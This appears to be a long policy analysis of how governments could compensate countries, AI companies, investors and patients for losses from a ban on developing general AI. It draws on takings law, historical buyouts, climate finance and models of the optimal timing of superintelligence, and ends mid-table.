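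The Yasuní plan had the same free-rider problem as the earlier example, in which a state enjoyed lower risk without joining. Every country would benefit if Ecuador left the oil in the ground, whether or not it had contributed, so each could wait for the others to pay. Some potential donors also worried that if they paid Ecuador not to drill, every country with oil under a forest could ask for the same, including some that had never meant to drill there.

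The price didn't keep up with Ecuador's loss either. Oil became more expensive after 2007, and by 2013 the government valued the reserves at around $18 billion. Even if donors had paid the full $3.6 billion for leaving the reserves untouched, Ecuador would have received about a fifth of their estimated value, and a later government might well have started drilling.

A payment for not building general AI would face these problems, and donors would also be unable to verify the loss they were compensating. Oil has a world price, and geologists can estimate how much of it is underground, so donors could at least check Ecuador's figures. A government could claim that general AI would have added 2 per cent a year to its country's growth, or 5 per cent, and the coalition would have no evidence to refute either figure.

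The coalition could avoid arguing over how much each state would lose by publishing one payment formula for all states, based on measurable things such as population, average income and the number of AI chips a country places under inspection. No state could then raise its payment by exaggerating its loss. Some states with unusually large losses would find the payment too small and stay out. If one of them could build general AI by itself, the coalition would have to bargain with it separately or rely on penalties.

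## Paying companies and investors for lost assets

Governments that agreed to restrict general AI would still face resistance from the companies building it. A buyout would pay those companies and their investors for assets that the restriction makes worthless. The cost would depend on what the assets could still earn under the restriction and whether the law entitles their owners to compensation.

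### What a restriction would strand

A stranded asset is one that loses most of its value earlier than its owner expected. AI companies are rapidly buying assets that could be stranded. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, much of it for AI. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts this year's worldwide spending on data centres at almost $1 trillion.

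Companies have also promised to keep spending. *شركات التكنولوجيا الكبرى تخصص 3 تريليونات دولار للإنفاق على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), in the Saudi business newspaper الاقتصادية, puts the combined commitments of those four companies and Oracle at more than $3 trillion, some of it spread over decades. Anthropic rents most of its computers. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that it has commitments of at least $542 billion, plus SpaceX deals worth up to $120.5 billion and leases worth $125.2 billion. The total is roughly $800 billion, as Mowshowitz (2026) also reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. That is about 17 years of revenue at Anthropic's rate in the second quarter of 2026.

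Most AI chips do work that would still be allowed under a rule permitting only narrow AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that the five leading developers used the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100 chips at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the worldwide total in operation at around 16 million, so the five used about 38 per cent. OpenAI used roughly half of its computing power to develop models and half to run them for customers. If the other four did the same, developing frontier models took about 19 per cent of the world's AI chips. That share is probably rising, because OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding chips faster than everyone else.

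Owners could rent out the chips that the rule left idle. Computing power was scarce in 2026, and Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30 per cent. But if a fifth of all chips came onto the market at once, prices would fall. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt data centre with recent chips earns nearly $200 million a month, so a 25 per cent fall in rents would cost its owner almost $50 million a month.

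MIRI's limits on chip research might reduce this loss, because a server that Google expects to use for six years might then stay competitive until it wore out.

| Asset | Under a rule like MIRI's draft |
|---|---|
| Data centres and chips | Still useful for existing models and narrow AI, probably at lower rents |
| Contracts for future computing power | The buyer may owe money for capacity it no longer needs |
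| General models already on sale | Still earn money, with no better model to compete against |
| Finished but unreleased general models | Valuable if the developer finished training before the rule began |
| Unfinished general models above the ban line | Almost worthless, since nobody may complete them |
| Shares | Lose the part of their price that reflected future general models |

Several companies and investors could claim for the same loss. For example, an AI developer might have agreed to pay a cloud company $10 billion for computing power that it no longer needs. If the cloud company can rent the same computers to someone else for $7 billion, the loss is $3 billion. The developer could claim it as a useless contract, the cloud company as an unpaid bill, and the shareholders of whichever company bore it as a fall in the value of their shares. A government that accepted all three claims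 would pay $9 billion. These claims would be hard to separate because Amazon, Google and Microsoft are Anthropic's suppliers, investors and customers.

Share prices would also be a poor measure of what the rule cost. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, reports that Alphabet lost $500 billion in market value in one day in October 2026 after disappointing results. If a government had announced a ban that morning, nobody could have said how much of the fall the ban caused.

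### When American law requires payment

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. If officials seized a company's chips, they would almost certainly have to pay. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, argues that Senator Sanders's plan to take half of the shares in AI companies would require payment for the same reason. But a ban on training general AI would only restrict what owners could do with their chips, which would give them a much weaker claim to compensation. Hodges and La Fetra (2025), in *Sheetz v. County of El Dorado*, quote a 2021 Supreme Court opinion that distinguishes between taking property and restricting its use.

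Peter Mugler built a brewery in Salina, Kansas, in 1877 for $10,000. Three years later the state banned making alcohol except for "medical, scientific, and mechanical purposes", much as MIRI's draft would ban large training runs but allow exemptions for medicine. The brewery was worth at most $2,500 for anything but brewing, so Mugler lost at least three-quarters of its value. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the state owed him nothing, reasoning that banning a harmful use of property does not take it for the public's benefit.

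The outcome had been uncertain. The year before, according to Oxford University Press' *State of Kansas v. Walruff*, a federal judge ruled that Kansas could not close a lawful brewery without paying for it. That brewery was worth $50,000 for making beer and no more than $5,000 for any other use. Even Mugler's lawyer accepted that a state could ban the manufacture of dynamite, because it endangers other people. A government defending a ban on general AI would argue that general AI is closer to dynamite than to beer because it poses the same kind of danger.

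Courts now judge most restrictions by a test from *Penn Central* (1978), a case about Grand Central Terminal in New York. The owner, a railway company, wanted to build an office tower above the station, and the city refused because the station was a landmark. *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser, 2026) lists the three factors that courts weigh: how much value the owner lost, whether the rule upset reasonable expectations behind the investment, and how closely the government's action resembled an ordinary seizure of property. The company could still run the station profitably, so the city did not have to pay.

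AI companies would probably do badly on this test. They could still sell their existing models, just as the railway company could still run its station. Investors have also had plenty of warning. The technology analyst David Linthicum told Fortune in June 2026 that anyone betting on AI companies should have seen government intervention coming. *TakeTok*, a legal commentary on the American law against TikTok, argues that the government owes no compensation when it bans a foreign web service. A company would have a better case if officials had encouraged it to build something that they later banned.

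The main exception is total loss. In 1986 David Lucas paid $975,000 for two beachfront plots in South Carolina, and two years later the state banned building houses on them. In *Lucas* (1992), the Supreme Court held that a government must pay if its rule leaves land with no economically beneficial use, unless older law would already have forbidden that use. A developer might try to apply the same rule to an unfinished model. If a developer worth $100 billion had spent $5 billion on the model, it would lose the whole model but only 5 per cent of its own value. Courts usually consider the whole property, which favours the government. The Court also said in *Lucas* that owners of goods, unlike owners of land, should expect that new rules might make their property worthless.

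The inspections in MIRI's draft might cause the government more legal trouble than the ban itself. Developers protect model weights as trade secrets, which the Supreme Court has treated as property since 1984. The draft would have developers show their code to American and Chinese inspectors. A trade secret loses its legal protection once it becomes public, so if an inspector leaked the code, the developer could claim a total loss. AI companies have already brought such claims. xAI, for example, sued California over a law that makes developers publish information about their training data. LawAI explains that the company alleges both an outright taking and an excessive restriction. In March 2026 a judge refused to block the law, and xAI appealed.

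Musser recommends that AI laws include a procedure for claiming compensation. A federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law on tobacco ingredients because it had no such procedure, whereas the Supreme Court approved a pesticide law that sent disputes to arbitration. A claims procedure would be worth having even if the government expected to win most cases. *Per Se Non-Takings* finds that the current Supreme Court increasingly sides with owners, although American courts still reject many kinds of claim outright.

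### Claims under investment treaties

Foreign investors may have another way to claim, because many countries have signed treaties that let investors from one country bring a case against another's government before a panel of arbitrators. The closest precedent for a ban on a dangerous product is the case of Methanex, a Canadian methanol producer. California banned a petrol additive made with methanol after the additive got into drinking water, and Methanex claimed $970 million from the United States.

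Methanex lost in 2005. The arbitrators held that a government does not owe compensation for a fair, non-discriminatory rule with a public purpose, unless it had specifically promised the investor not to make such a rule. Governments that attracted data centres by promising stable regulation might therefore be in a weaker position than California was.

States that joined an AI agreement could protect one another by ruling out investors' treaty claims over its restrictions. The Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement, lets its members rule out such claims over tobacco controls.

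### Cases in which owners received money

Governments have often paid owners more than the law clearly required.

| Case | Owners received | Who paid | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany's brown-coal exit, 2020 | €4.35 billion | Taxpayers | To agree closing dates and avoid lawsuits |
| Germany's nuclear exit, 2021 settlement | €2.43 billion | Taxpayers | A court had ruled that some compensation was due |
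| US tobacco quotas, 2004 | About $10 billion over ten years | Tobacco companies | To win farmers' support for ending the quotas |
| Abolition of British slavery, 1833 | £20 million | Taxpayers | To get the law through Parliament |

Germany's nuclear phase-out is the most useful guide to which investments deserve protection. The government extended the lives of the country's reactors in late 2010, then reversed the decision in March 2011 after the Fukushima disaster. In 2016 the constitutional court upheld the faster phase-out, but ruled that companies could claim for money they had spent because of the extension and for some electricity that an earlier law had entitled them to generate. The Swedish company Vattenfall had also brought a treaty claim for more than €4 billion, which it dropped in a 2021 settlement in return for about €1.4 billion.

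For brown coal, the government negotiated compensation with two companies, RWE and LEAG. Critics said that it paid too much, because rising carbon prices would have closed many of the plants anyway. RWE later agreed to stop burning brown coal in 2030 instead of 2038 without further compensation, which suggests the critics were at least partly right.

The government used a cheaper method, an auction, to close plants that burn hard coal. Owners bid the lowest sum they would accept to close, and the lowest bids generally won. The first round cost about €66,000 per megawatt, well below the maximum of €165,000. Owners who waited too long risked having to close without compensation, so they had a reason to bid low. A government that wanted to buy AI chips could run the same kind of auction.

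The American tobacco buyout compensated people for losing a privilege. Since the 1930s, federal quotas had limited how much tobacco each farm could sell, which kept prices up and made the quotas valuable. Congress abolished them in 2004 and paid quota owners $7 a pound and growers $3 a pound. A family that owned a 10,000-pound quota and grew the tobacco itself received $100,000, while a retired owner who had rented out the same quota received $70,000.

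A narrow-only rule could create a similar privilege for the owners of existing general models. If governments later had to restrict those models too, the owners might demand compensation for losing profits that the first rule had helped to create.

Britain's payment to slave-owners is the clearest warning that compensation can go to the wrong people. The owners received about £25 for each of the roughly 800,000 people they had enslaved, who received nothing. Most of those people then had to work for their former owners as "apprentices", without pay for up to 45 hours a week, so their labour also helped compensate the owners. The government borrowed most of the money, and taxpayers finished repaying the debt only in 2015.

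The politics of compensation could resemble those of abolishing slavery, though AI investors have done nothing comparable to enslaving people. Companies can calculate their losses and threaten to sue, while the patients who would have benefited from general AI don't know who they are. Other groups can get help too when they have political influence. When Germany decided to phase out coal, the government promised coal-mining regions up to €40 billion, about nine times what it paid the brown-coal companies.

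### Whether a buyout is worth the money

The best reason to pay companies is that the harm from delaying a restriction could far outweigh the cost of paying them. Suppose $50 billion would persuade them to drop their opposition, and a restriction would then begin a year earlier. Suppose also that each year without it carries a 0.5 per cent chance that AI kills everyone. The payment would then prevent about 1.7 million expected deaths in the United States alone, at roughly $29,000 each. American regulators routinely support safety rules that cost millions of dollars for each death they prevent.

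But the payment is worth this much only if the restriction would have come later without it. Companies would have an incentive to exaggerate how long they could delay it. The same calculation could justify paying them $500 billion, so a government can't use it to tell when it is paying too much.

A buyout could also encourage companies to build more before the ban. As Kaplow argued, investors take too little account of a risk if they expect taxpayers to cover it. A United Nations climate scheme had a version of this problem when it paid refrigerant factories, mostly in China and India, to destroy a greenhouse gas they produced as waste. The payments far exceeded the cost of destroying the gas, and some factories appear to have made more refrigerant so they would have more waste to destroy.

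Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If a government compensated them for everything they bought before a ban took effect, three months of debate at that rate of spending could add $210 billion to the possible claims. The government could prevent this by announcing early that it would not pay for anything bought or ordered after a certain date. It would need a similar cutoff for exempting existing models from the ban, or developers would rush to finish the most powerful models they could, since these would be valuable for as long as the ban lasted.

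The government could also limit payments to money already spent, minus what the asset is still worth. If a company bought servers for $10 billion and expected them to last six years, after two years it would have about $6.7 billion left to recover. If it could sell them for $5 billion, its loss would be about $1.7 billion. The company would receive nothing for the profits it had hoped to make from general AI.

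Many supporters of a restriction would object to paying companies and investors for lost assets. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* states, under the heading "No Corporate Welfare", that AI companies should not "be exempted from regulatory oversight or receive government bailouts". Paying for chips that the government seizes would not breach this principle, because the government would owe any owner the same. Paying investors for a fall in the value of their shares would be much closer to a bailout, because they bought the shares knowing that AI development might prove too dangerous to continue.

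The money would also have better uses. One per cent of what the four companies expect to spend in 2026 is about $7.3 billion, more than the world spends in a year on research into neglected diseases. A government should therefore pay for property it takes, and perhaps for moving chips into monitored buildings, but not for lost share value. If it had to offer more to get the restriction passed, it could put the companies' payments and the money for patients in the same law, so that lobbyists could not get one without the other.

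## Whether promises of compensation would be kept and believed

A government can pay a company for its chips on the day it takes them, but patients and poorer countries would keep losing for as long as a narrow-only rule lasted, which might be decades. Most of their compensation would therefore have to come later, from governments that had not made the promise themselves. A country that expected the payments to stop would have good reason to oppose the rule from the start.

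### The promise as a game

The commitment problem is the difficulty of making a promise believable when the promiser will later gain by breaking it. Suppose a group of rich countries wants a restriction that is worth $100 billion to them. A group of poorer countries would lose $60 billion from it and can block it. The rich countries offer $80 billion, payable once the restriction is in force. If the poorer countries accept, the rich countries then decide whether to pay.

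| | Rich countries | Poorer countries |
|---|---|---|
| Poorer countries refuse | 0 | 0 |
| They accept, and the rich countries pay | +$20 billion | +$20 billion |
| They accept, and the rich countries don't pay | +$100 billion | −$60 billion |

Once the restriction is in force, the rich countries do better by keeping the money they promised. The poorer countries expect this, so they refuse a deal that would have given each side $20 billion.

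Governments sometimes keep promises that have become inconvenient, so the poorer countries might think there is some chance of payment. They should accept only if that chance is above 75 per cent, the point at which it multiplied by $80 billion equals $60 billion. Raising the offer to $100 billion, the most the rich countries could pay without losing, would lower the required chance to 60 per cent, but it would also give the rich countries more to gain by breaking their word.

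A promise of compensation is easier to believe if the poorer countries can undo the restriction. Suppose the restriction is worth $10 billion a year to the rich countries and costs the poorer ones $6 billion a year, and the rich countries agree to pay $8 billion a year. If they skip a payment, they save $8 billion, but the poorer countries then end the restriction. The rich countries lose their net gain of $2 billion in every later year, which is worth $20 billion today at a discount rate of 10 per cent. Paying is the better choice, so the poorer countries can accept the promise. However, a finance minister who expects to leave office in three years may count only $6 billion of that loss and skip the payment anyway.

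The poorer countries also have to be able to undo the restriction quickly. If they needed three years to rebuild the AI programmes they had closed, the rich countries could stop paying and still benefit from the restriction during that time. The rich countries would save about $22 billion in today's money and lose about $17 billion later, so they would be better off not paying.

Paying part of the $80 billion at the start makes it easier to accept:

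| Paid at the start | Chance of receiving the rest that would justify accepting |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Above 75% |
| $20 billion | Above 67% |
| $40 billion | Above 50% |
| $60 billion | Any chance at all |

The rich countries then take on the risk, as they would with any payment made on signature. After receiving $60 billion, the poorer countries could go back to building general AI and lose only the last $20 billion.

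China could block the rule or end it, but most poorer countries, and patients like Ben, could do neither, so they would depend almost entirely on the payer's goodwill.

### Climate finance

In 2009 rich countries promised to mobilise $100 billion a year by 2020 to help poorer ones cut emissions and adapt to climate change. According to the OECD's *Developed countries exceed USD 100 billion climate finance goal* (2026), 2024 was the third year in a row in which they passed that figure, so they reached it in 2022, two years late. The 2024 total was $136.7 billion, more than a third above the goal (Down To Earth, *Developed economies deliver $136.7 billion in climate finance in 2024*).

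This is a better record than climate campaigners sometimes suggest, but much of the total would be poor compensation. Private investment made up $30.5 billion, and most of the public money was loans. If a country borrows $100 million at 2 per cent when a bank would have charged 5 per cent, it gains about $3 million a year, not $100 million. Low-income countries received only 7 per cent of the total.

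In 2024 governments agreed on a successor goal of at least $300 billion a year by 2035. Donors usually support such goals with individual multi-year pledges, nearly all of which expired in 2025. Gabbatiss (2026), in *Climate-finance pledges fall 70% as countries meet at COP31*, found that only five countries had announced new ones by November 2026. These total about $12 billion a year, down from around $40 billion. The UN climate summit that month made no decision on a proposed $120 billion target for adaptation, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026).

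Donors had largely honoured the earlier pledges. In 2024, direct government finance roughly matched what they had promised, although some countries fell short and others gave more. The larger failure was that most donors did not replace those pledges when they ran out. A restriction on AI might last much longer than any pledge a government would make, so every few years recipients would again face the risk that pledges would expire without being replaced.

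The UN's loss and damage fund, which governments agreed to create in 2022, is closer to compensation. It is meant to help poorer countries recover from floods, droughts and other harm linked to climate change. The table shows what has happened to its money, using figures from Carbon Brief's *Nepal’s $20m ‘loss-and-damage’ claim only covers 0.7% of flood costs* (2026) and the Loss and Damage Collaboration's *From plans to action*.

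| Stage | Amount |
|---|---|
| Countries' requests, December 2025 to July 2026 | $2.8 billion |
| Donors' pledges | $822 million |
| Pledges with a signed agreement, May 2026 | $592 million |
| Payments into the fund, May 2026 | $456 million |
| Payments to countries, September 2026 | 0 |

Disaster-hit countries were still waiting for money from the climate loss and damage fund at the end of November, according to SEJ's *Climate Loss And Damage Fund Exists, But The Money Doesn't* (2026). The fund had hundreds of millions of dollars unspent, so donors aren't responsible for all of the delay. ActionAid USA's *Starved for Resources* (2026) blames much of it on the arrangements of the World Bank, which hosts the fund. Some of the remaining money isn't due until 2028.

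Even a signed agreement may be broken. Britain halved its pledge to the Green Climate Fund in 2026. *Loss & Damage Fund* (Palmuu, 2026) reports that a campaigner told the board of a separate fund, for loss and damage, that a rich country had broken a signed agreement by making such a cut.

### COVAX

COVAX, which Gavi helped run, was set up in 2020 to get COVID-19 vaccines to every country, whatever its income. It is a useful test of compensation in kind because the donors needed the vaccines too. By December 2020 they had pledged $2.4 billion, but Gavi had received only $400 million, according to Gavi's *COVAX Resource Mobilisation Update* (2021). That was enough to reserve 600 million doses.

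India then banned vaccine exports, which stopped deliveries from COVAX's main supplier. Verdict reports that COVAX had expected 640 million doses by June 2021, 480 million of them under legally binding contracts, and received 105 million. Rich countries also promised to donate nearly 900 million doses. Devex's *The EU promised 200M vaccine doses. How many has it delivered* reports that they had shipped about a tenth of these by late August.

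COVAX planned to deliver two billion doses in 2021 but cut its target to 930 million. Health Policy Watch's *COVAX delivers one billionth COVID-19 vaccine* reports that it reached a billion doses in January 2022, and it later passed 1.7 billion. This was a major achievement, but doses that arrived after a wave of infection came too late to protect people from it. A government that promised poorer countries the medicines found by its narrow AI might likewise keep them at home if its own hospitals ran short.

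### Trade Adjustment Assistance

The United States has decades of experience compensating people who lose from a policy that benefits most of the country. Trade Adjustment Assistance, which began in 1962, gave retraining and income support to workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition. The law behind it had an expiry date, and from July 2022 officials could not approve new workers, as the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers* (2022) explains. By March 2025, 1,147 petitions covering 192,296 workers were awaiting a decision, according to the US Department of Labor's *TAA Termination Fact Sheet* (2025). In March 2026, members of the House introduced a bill to revive the programme.

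Congress had last renewed the programme in 2015, together with the president's authority to negotiate trade deals that Congress can't amend. That authority expired in 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). As long as presidents wanted the authority renewed, the workers' supporters could bargain for help in return. When the help ended, existing trade agreements remained in force, so workers could still lose their jobs because of those agreements, but without the compensation that had helped to get the agreements passed.

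Researchers disagree about how much the programme helped. In a 2012 evaluation for the Department of Labor, Peter Schochet and colleagues compared participants with similar workers who had claimed ordinary unemployment benefits. The participants still earned less four years later, partly because many had spent a long time in training. But people who chose retraining may have had worse prospects to begin with.

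Benjamin Hyman (2018) avoided this problem by using the fact that some officials approved many more petitions than others, so a worker's chance of getting help depended partly on who happened to read the petition. From the records of about 300,000 workers, he estimated that approval raised earnings by around $50,000 over ten years, although the yearly gain had disappeared by the end. This result is more convincing, and it suggests that compensation can work well for people who actually receive it.

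### The aid cuts of 2025 and 2026

Aid from the main donor countries fell by 23.1 per cent between 2024 and 2025, according to preliminary figures cited by the Global Fund for AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. The fund had asked donors for $18 billion for its next three-year cycle, and by March 2026 they had pledged $12.65 billion, about 70 per cent of that. Devex's *Global Fund raised $11.34 billion with a surprising US pledge* reports that the United States pledged $4.6 billion, although it was expected to give little after dismantling much of its aid system. European pledges fell from €4.3 billion to just over €3 billion, according to Euronews (2026).

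Countries that depended on the Global Fund lost money they had already planned to spend. The fund had allocated $13.1 billion for 2023 to 2025, then cut this by $1.43 billion during the cycle. For 2026 to 2028 it is allocating $10.78 billion, according to Devex's *Global Fund fundraising shortfall hits country allocations*.

Some of the shortfall came from donors' budget problems rather than the Global Fund's performance. The European Commission said it missed the pledging summit because the funding cycle fell between two of its long-term budgets and it could not legally commit money across both. Health Policy Watch's *Global Fund Faces $5bn Shortfall as France Slashes Support, EU Delays Pledge* also reports that a French government without a majority struggled to pass any budget. An AI compensation fund that relied on yearly budgets would be exposed to the same problems, and it would probably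 have less public sympathy than a fund for children with malaria.

### Whether compensation wins public support

Compensating people does not always win their support for a policy. Canada and Switzerland returned much of their carbon tax revenue to residents. Canada's federal tax began in 2019, and about 80 per cent of households in the provinces where it applied got back more than they paid. The 2035 Initiative's *Rebate schemes haven't fixed the politics of carbon pricing* summarises surveys from both countries, which found that the payments had done little to make the taxes more popular.

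Many people did not know they had received rebates. Just after the Canadian rebates arrived, only 55 per cent of people in Ontario knew they had received one. In Saskatchewan 75 per cent knew, but people there guessed an average of $268 when the true amount was $444. Swiss residents receive theirs as a discount on health insurance, and after more than a decade 85 per cent did not know about it.

Researchers showed some Canadians a copy of their own tax return with the carbon tax rebate highlighted. This didn't change their support for the tax, but it made them, especially Conservative voters, more likely to think they paid more than they got back. In Switzerland, similar information modestly increased support for the existing carbon tax but not for a higher one. Canada abolished its consumer carbon tax in 2025, and the rebates ended with it.

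Thomas Douenne and Adrien Fabre surveyed about 3,000 people in France in 2019, soon after the Yellow Vest protests against a fuel tax. They described a higher carbon tax that would pay every adult an equal share of the proceeds. They estimated that 70 per cent of households would gain, but only 14 per cent of respondents expected to. Douenne and Fabre calculated that most people would approve of the tax if they understood its effects. But when respondents were corrected, few believed it, and those who did change their minds tended to do so after bad news.

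A study of American elections by Yotam Margalit (2011), however, found that the president's party lost votes where foreign competition had destroyed jobs, but lost fewer where the government had approved more of the affected workers for Trade Adjustment Assistance. Those workers knew what they had lost, had applied for help and would almost certainly have noticed when it came. A carbon rebate was easier to miss because it was a small sum on a tax form, for a cost spread across hundreds of purchases.

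A researcher who lost a job because of an AI restriction and received two years' salary would know what the money was for. But a patient would probably never connect a new tuberculosis clinic with a cure that general AI might have found. Voters might also not believe officials who said the compensation exceeded a loss nobody could measure. A government that wanted political support would have to make payments large, direct and easy to recognise, even if spending the money on clinics did more good.

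### Making promises firmer

**An endowment** removes most of the need for trust, because the payer hands over the money before the restriction begins. A fund that paid out 5 per cent of its value each year would need $160 billion to provide $8 billion a year indefinitely, which is twenty years of payments at once. If the restriction ended after five years, the payer would have spent far too much unless the agreement required the fund to return the remainder.

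The money would also need protection from later governments. In 2016 Alaska's governor cut the yearly dividend from the state's oil fund roughly in half, although the fund had plenty of money. The state's supreme court upheld the cut. An AI fund would be safer with independent trustees in another country, but voters in the country that paid for it would then have little control over a very large sum.

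Gavi has used a cheaper method, in which its finance arm, the International Finance Facility for Immunisation, sells bonds backed by donors' long-term pledges and spends the proceeds immediately. A donor that later defaults would let down investors as well as poor countries, and it may need to borrow from investors again. The method adds interest and commits part of future aid budgets to repaying past spending.

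A government could instead **earmark** a tax for compensation, so that the money did not depend on each year's budget. The United States funded its tobacco quota buyout this way, with a levy on tobacco companies. But earmarked income rises and falls with whatever is taxed. The UN's Adaptation Fund relied heavily on a share of certain carbon credits, and its income collapsed when their price did. A tax on existing AI models would have a further drawback, because recipients would lose compensation if governments later had to restrict those models too.

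Recipients could also have **votes on the board**. Developing countries will keep a majority on the Adaptation Fund's new 17-member board, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*. A majority protects them from donors who would rather spend the money on their own consultants, but it can't make anyone contribute. Developing countries also hold most of the seats on the loss and damage board, and rich countries on that board still rejected a pledging event in 2026. Donors may even give less if they can't control the spending.

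Votes would be worth more if they covered something the payer wanted, such as exemptions for large medical models or changes to the limits on training. If poorer countries had to consent to those decisions, the payer would need their goodwill every year, much as American presidents needed Congress to renew their trade authority. But a country might then approve an unsafe model in return for money, or delay an urgent reduction in the limits because a payment was late.

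The strongest safeguard is a **lapse clause**, under which the restriction ends if the payments do. This lets the poorer countries undo the deal if they aren't paid, which gives the payer a reason to honour it. The Montreal Protocol came close to this by making developing countries' compliance depend on financial help, and donors have kept paying for over three decades. But the ozone layer could have recovered from a few more years of CFCs, whereas a single otherwise forbidden training run during a lapse might do permanent harm.

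The clause would also make the rule fragile. If a budget dispute had a 3 per cent chance of stopping the payments each year, the rule would have only a 54 per cent chance of lasting 20 years. Politicians who wanted general AI back could end the rule by blocking the money, without winning a vote on safety. Ecuador's Yasuní offer collapsed in roughly this way when donors didn't pay.

A country's threat to build general AI if its compensation is late is not very believable. A country that thought general AI might kill everyone would be foolish to build it over a late payment, though one that saw little danger might welcome the excuse to build it.

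A better penalty would tighten the rule for the payer instead of loosening it for everyone. A government that missed a payment could lose part of its allowance of AI chips, or forfeit a deposit worth two years of payments, until it caught up. If the yearly payment were $8 billion, the deposit would be $16 billion, a tenth of the cost of a full endowment. This would punish the government that broke its promise without making the world less safe. However, the United States and China would have to let other countries impose such penalties on them, and under MIRI's draft those two would control the council that decides whether to do so.

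## Whether the sums could match the losses

Deposits and endowments can make a promise of compensation believable, but to know how much to promise, a government must estimate what each group loses. That estimate depends heavily on how dangerous general AI is, how long the restriction lasts and how old the people in the group are.

### A formula for the loss

If a government measures losses against the future people could have expected with general AI, a group's loss is:

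loss = (1 − p) × G − N

Here p is the chance that general AI causes a catastrophe that the rule would prevent. G is the value of the group's future if general AI goes well, and N is the value of its future under the narrow-only rule. For Grace, the farm worker in the earlier example, the loss was 0.9 × 130 − 110 = 7. A negative result means the group gains from the rule.

The formula also works in years of life. Suppose general AI would end ageing, and the rule only delays it until it is safe. People who survive the delay get the same very long life either way, so the main question is whether they survive. If q is the chance of dying during the delay, N is roughly (1 − q) × G, and the formula becomes:

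loss = (q − p) × G

A person loses from the rule if the delay is more likely to kill them than general AI is. The table gives rough values of q for a rich country.

| | 10-year delay | 30-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy 20-year-old | 1% | 5% |
| 50-year-old | 6% | 40% |
| 80-year-old | 60% | Nearly 100% |

If the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent, a ten-year delay hurts only the 80-year-old, while a 30-year delay also hurts the 50-year-old. If the chance is 3 per cent, even a ten-year delay hurts the 50-year-old.

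People lose less from a delay if general AI would do less for them. Suppose it would add only 20 years to the 30 that the 50-year-old has left. They could then expect 50 years without a delay if all went well, and 30 + (0.94 × 20) = 48.8 years with a ten-year delay. The rule would leave them better off if the chance of catastrophe is above 2.4 per cent, instead of 6 per cent.

### Bostrom on the timing of superintelligence

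In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, so waiting is also deadly. Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive now.

In the simplest version of the argument, an average person has 40 years left, and superintelligence would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If p is the risk that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it immediately raises life expectancy when (1 − p) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

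Those figures compare launching now with never launching, whereas MIRI's draft would delay superintelligence until it was safe. Bostrom also models a delay during which safety research reduces the risk. In his model, waiting another year is worthwhile if the risk falls by more than a person's chance of dying that year and missing a launch that would have succeeded.

Suppose research cuts the risk of a failed launch by a tenth each year. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, the first year of waiting lowers it by 5 percentage points. An average person has a 2.5 per cent chance of dying in that year, but half the time the launch would have failed anyway, so their chance of missing a successful launch is about 1.25 per cent. If the risk starts at 5 per cent, waiting lowers it by 0.5 points, and the chance of missing a successful launch is about 2.4 per cent.

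| Risk today | Best delay | Best delay if people discount future years by 3% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years |

In these models, a halt of several decades is best only if the risk is high and safety research is slow. If the starting risk is 50 per cent, research cuts it by 1 per cent a year and the discount rate is the same, the best delay is 29 years. Bostrom generally favours developing the technology quickly and then pausing briefly before deployment, because researchers could learn more from the actual system than from weaker ones. A rule that allowed only narrow AI would stop development before that system was built.

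Waiting may carry other dangers too. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models the hazard from existing AI systems, which continues during a pause. Another month of delay is worthwhile only if the danger it prevents later exceeds the danger it adds in the meantime.

Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want superintelligence sooner than people who are comfortable and secure. But better medicine would make waiting less dangerous. If people became confident that treatments would slow ageing by 90 per cent within five years, a 50-year delay would carry roughly the risk of death that people now face in under ten years. Using narrow AI to develop such treatments would compensate patients better than any fund could.

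Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations, who would never exist if AI caused extinction. This omission is serious when deciding whether to restrict AI, but it matters less when deciding whom to compensate, since only people who exist can receive anything.

Haggstrom also doubts that most people would accept even a 1 per cent risk of extinction for a thousand-year life. If that is right, Bostrom greatly overstates what they would lose by waiting. Haggstrom wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, another critic argued that the same reasoning would have led earlier generations to gamble everything on slim chances of immortality. Bostrom, answering a different commenter, wrote that a focus on existing people may be only one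 part of a more plausible moral view.

### Jones on growth and extinction

Bostrom's results depend mainly on longer lives. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk faster economic growth would justify. Jones compares growth of 2 per cent a year without advanced AI with 10 per cent a year with it. The highest acceptable risk is:

1 − (value of the future without AI ÷ value of the future with AI)

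Whether compensation could match the losses depends on how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer, which Jones measures with a number called γ. If γ is 1, doubling a person's income does them the same amount of good whether they are rich or poor. If γ is 2, going from $10,000 to $20,000 does ten times as much good as going from $100,000 to $200,000.

| γ | Acceptable risk for faster growth | If AI also halves the death rate |
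|---|---|---|
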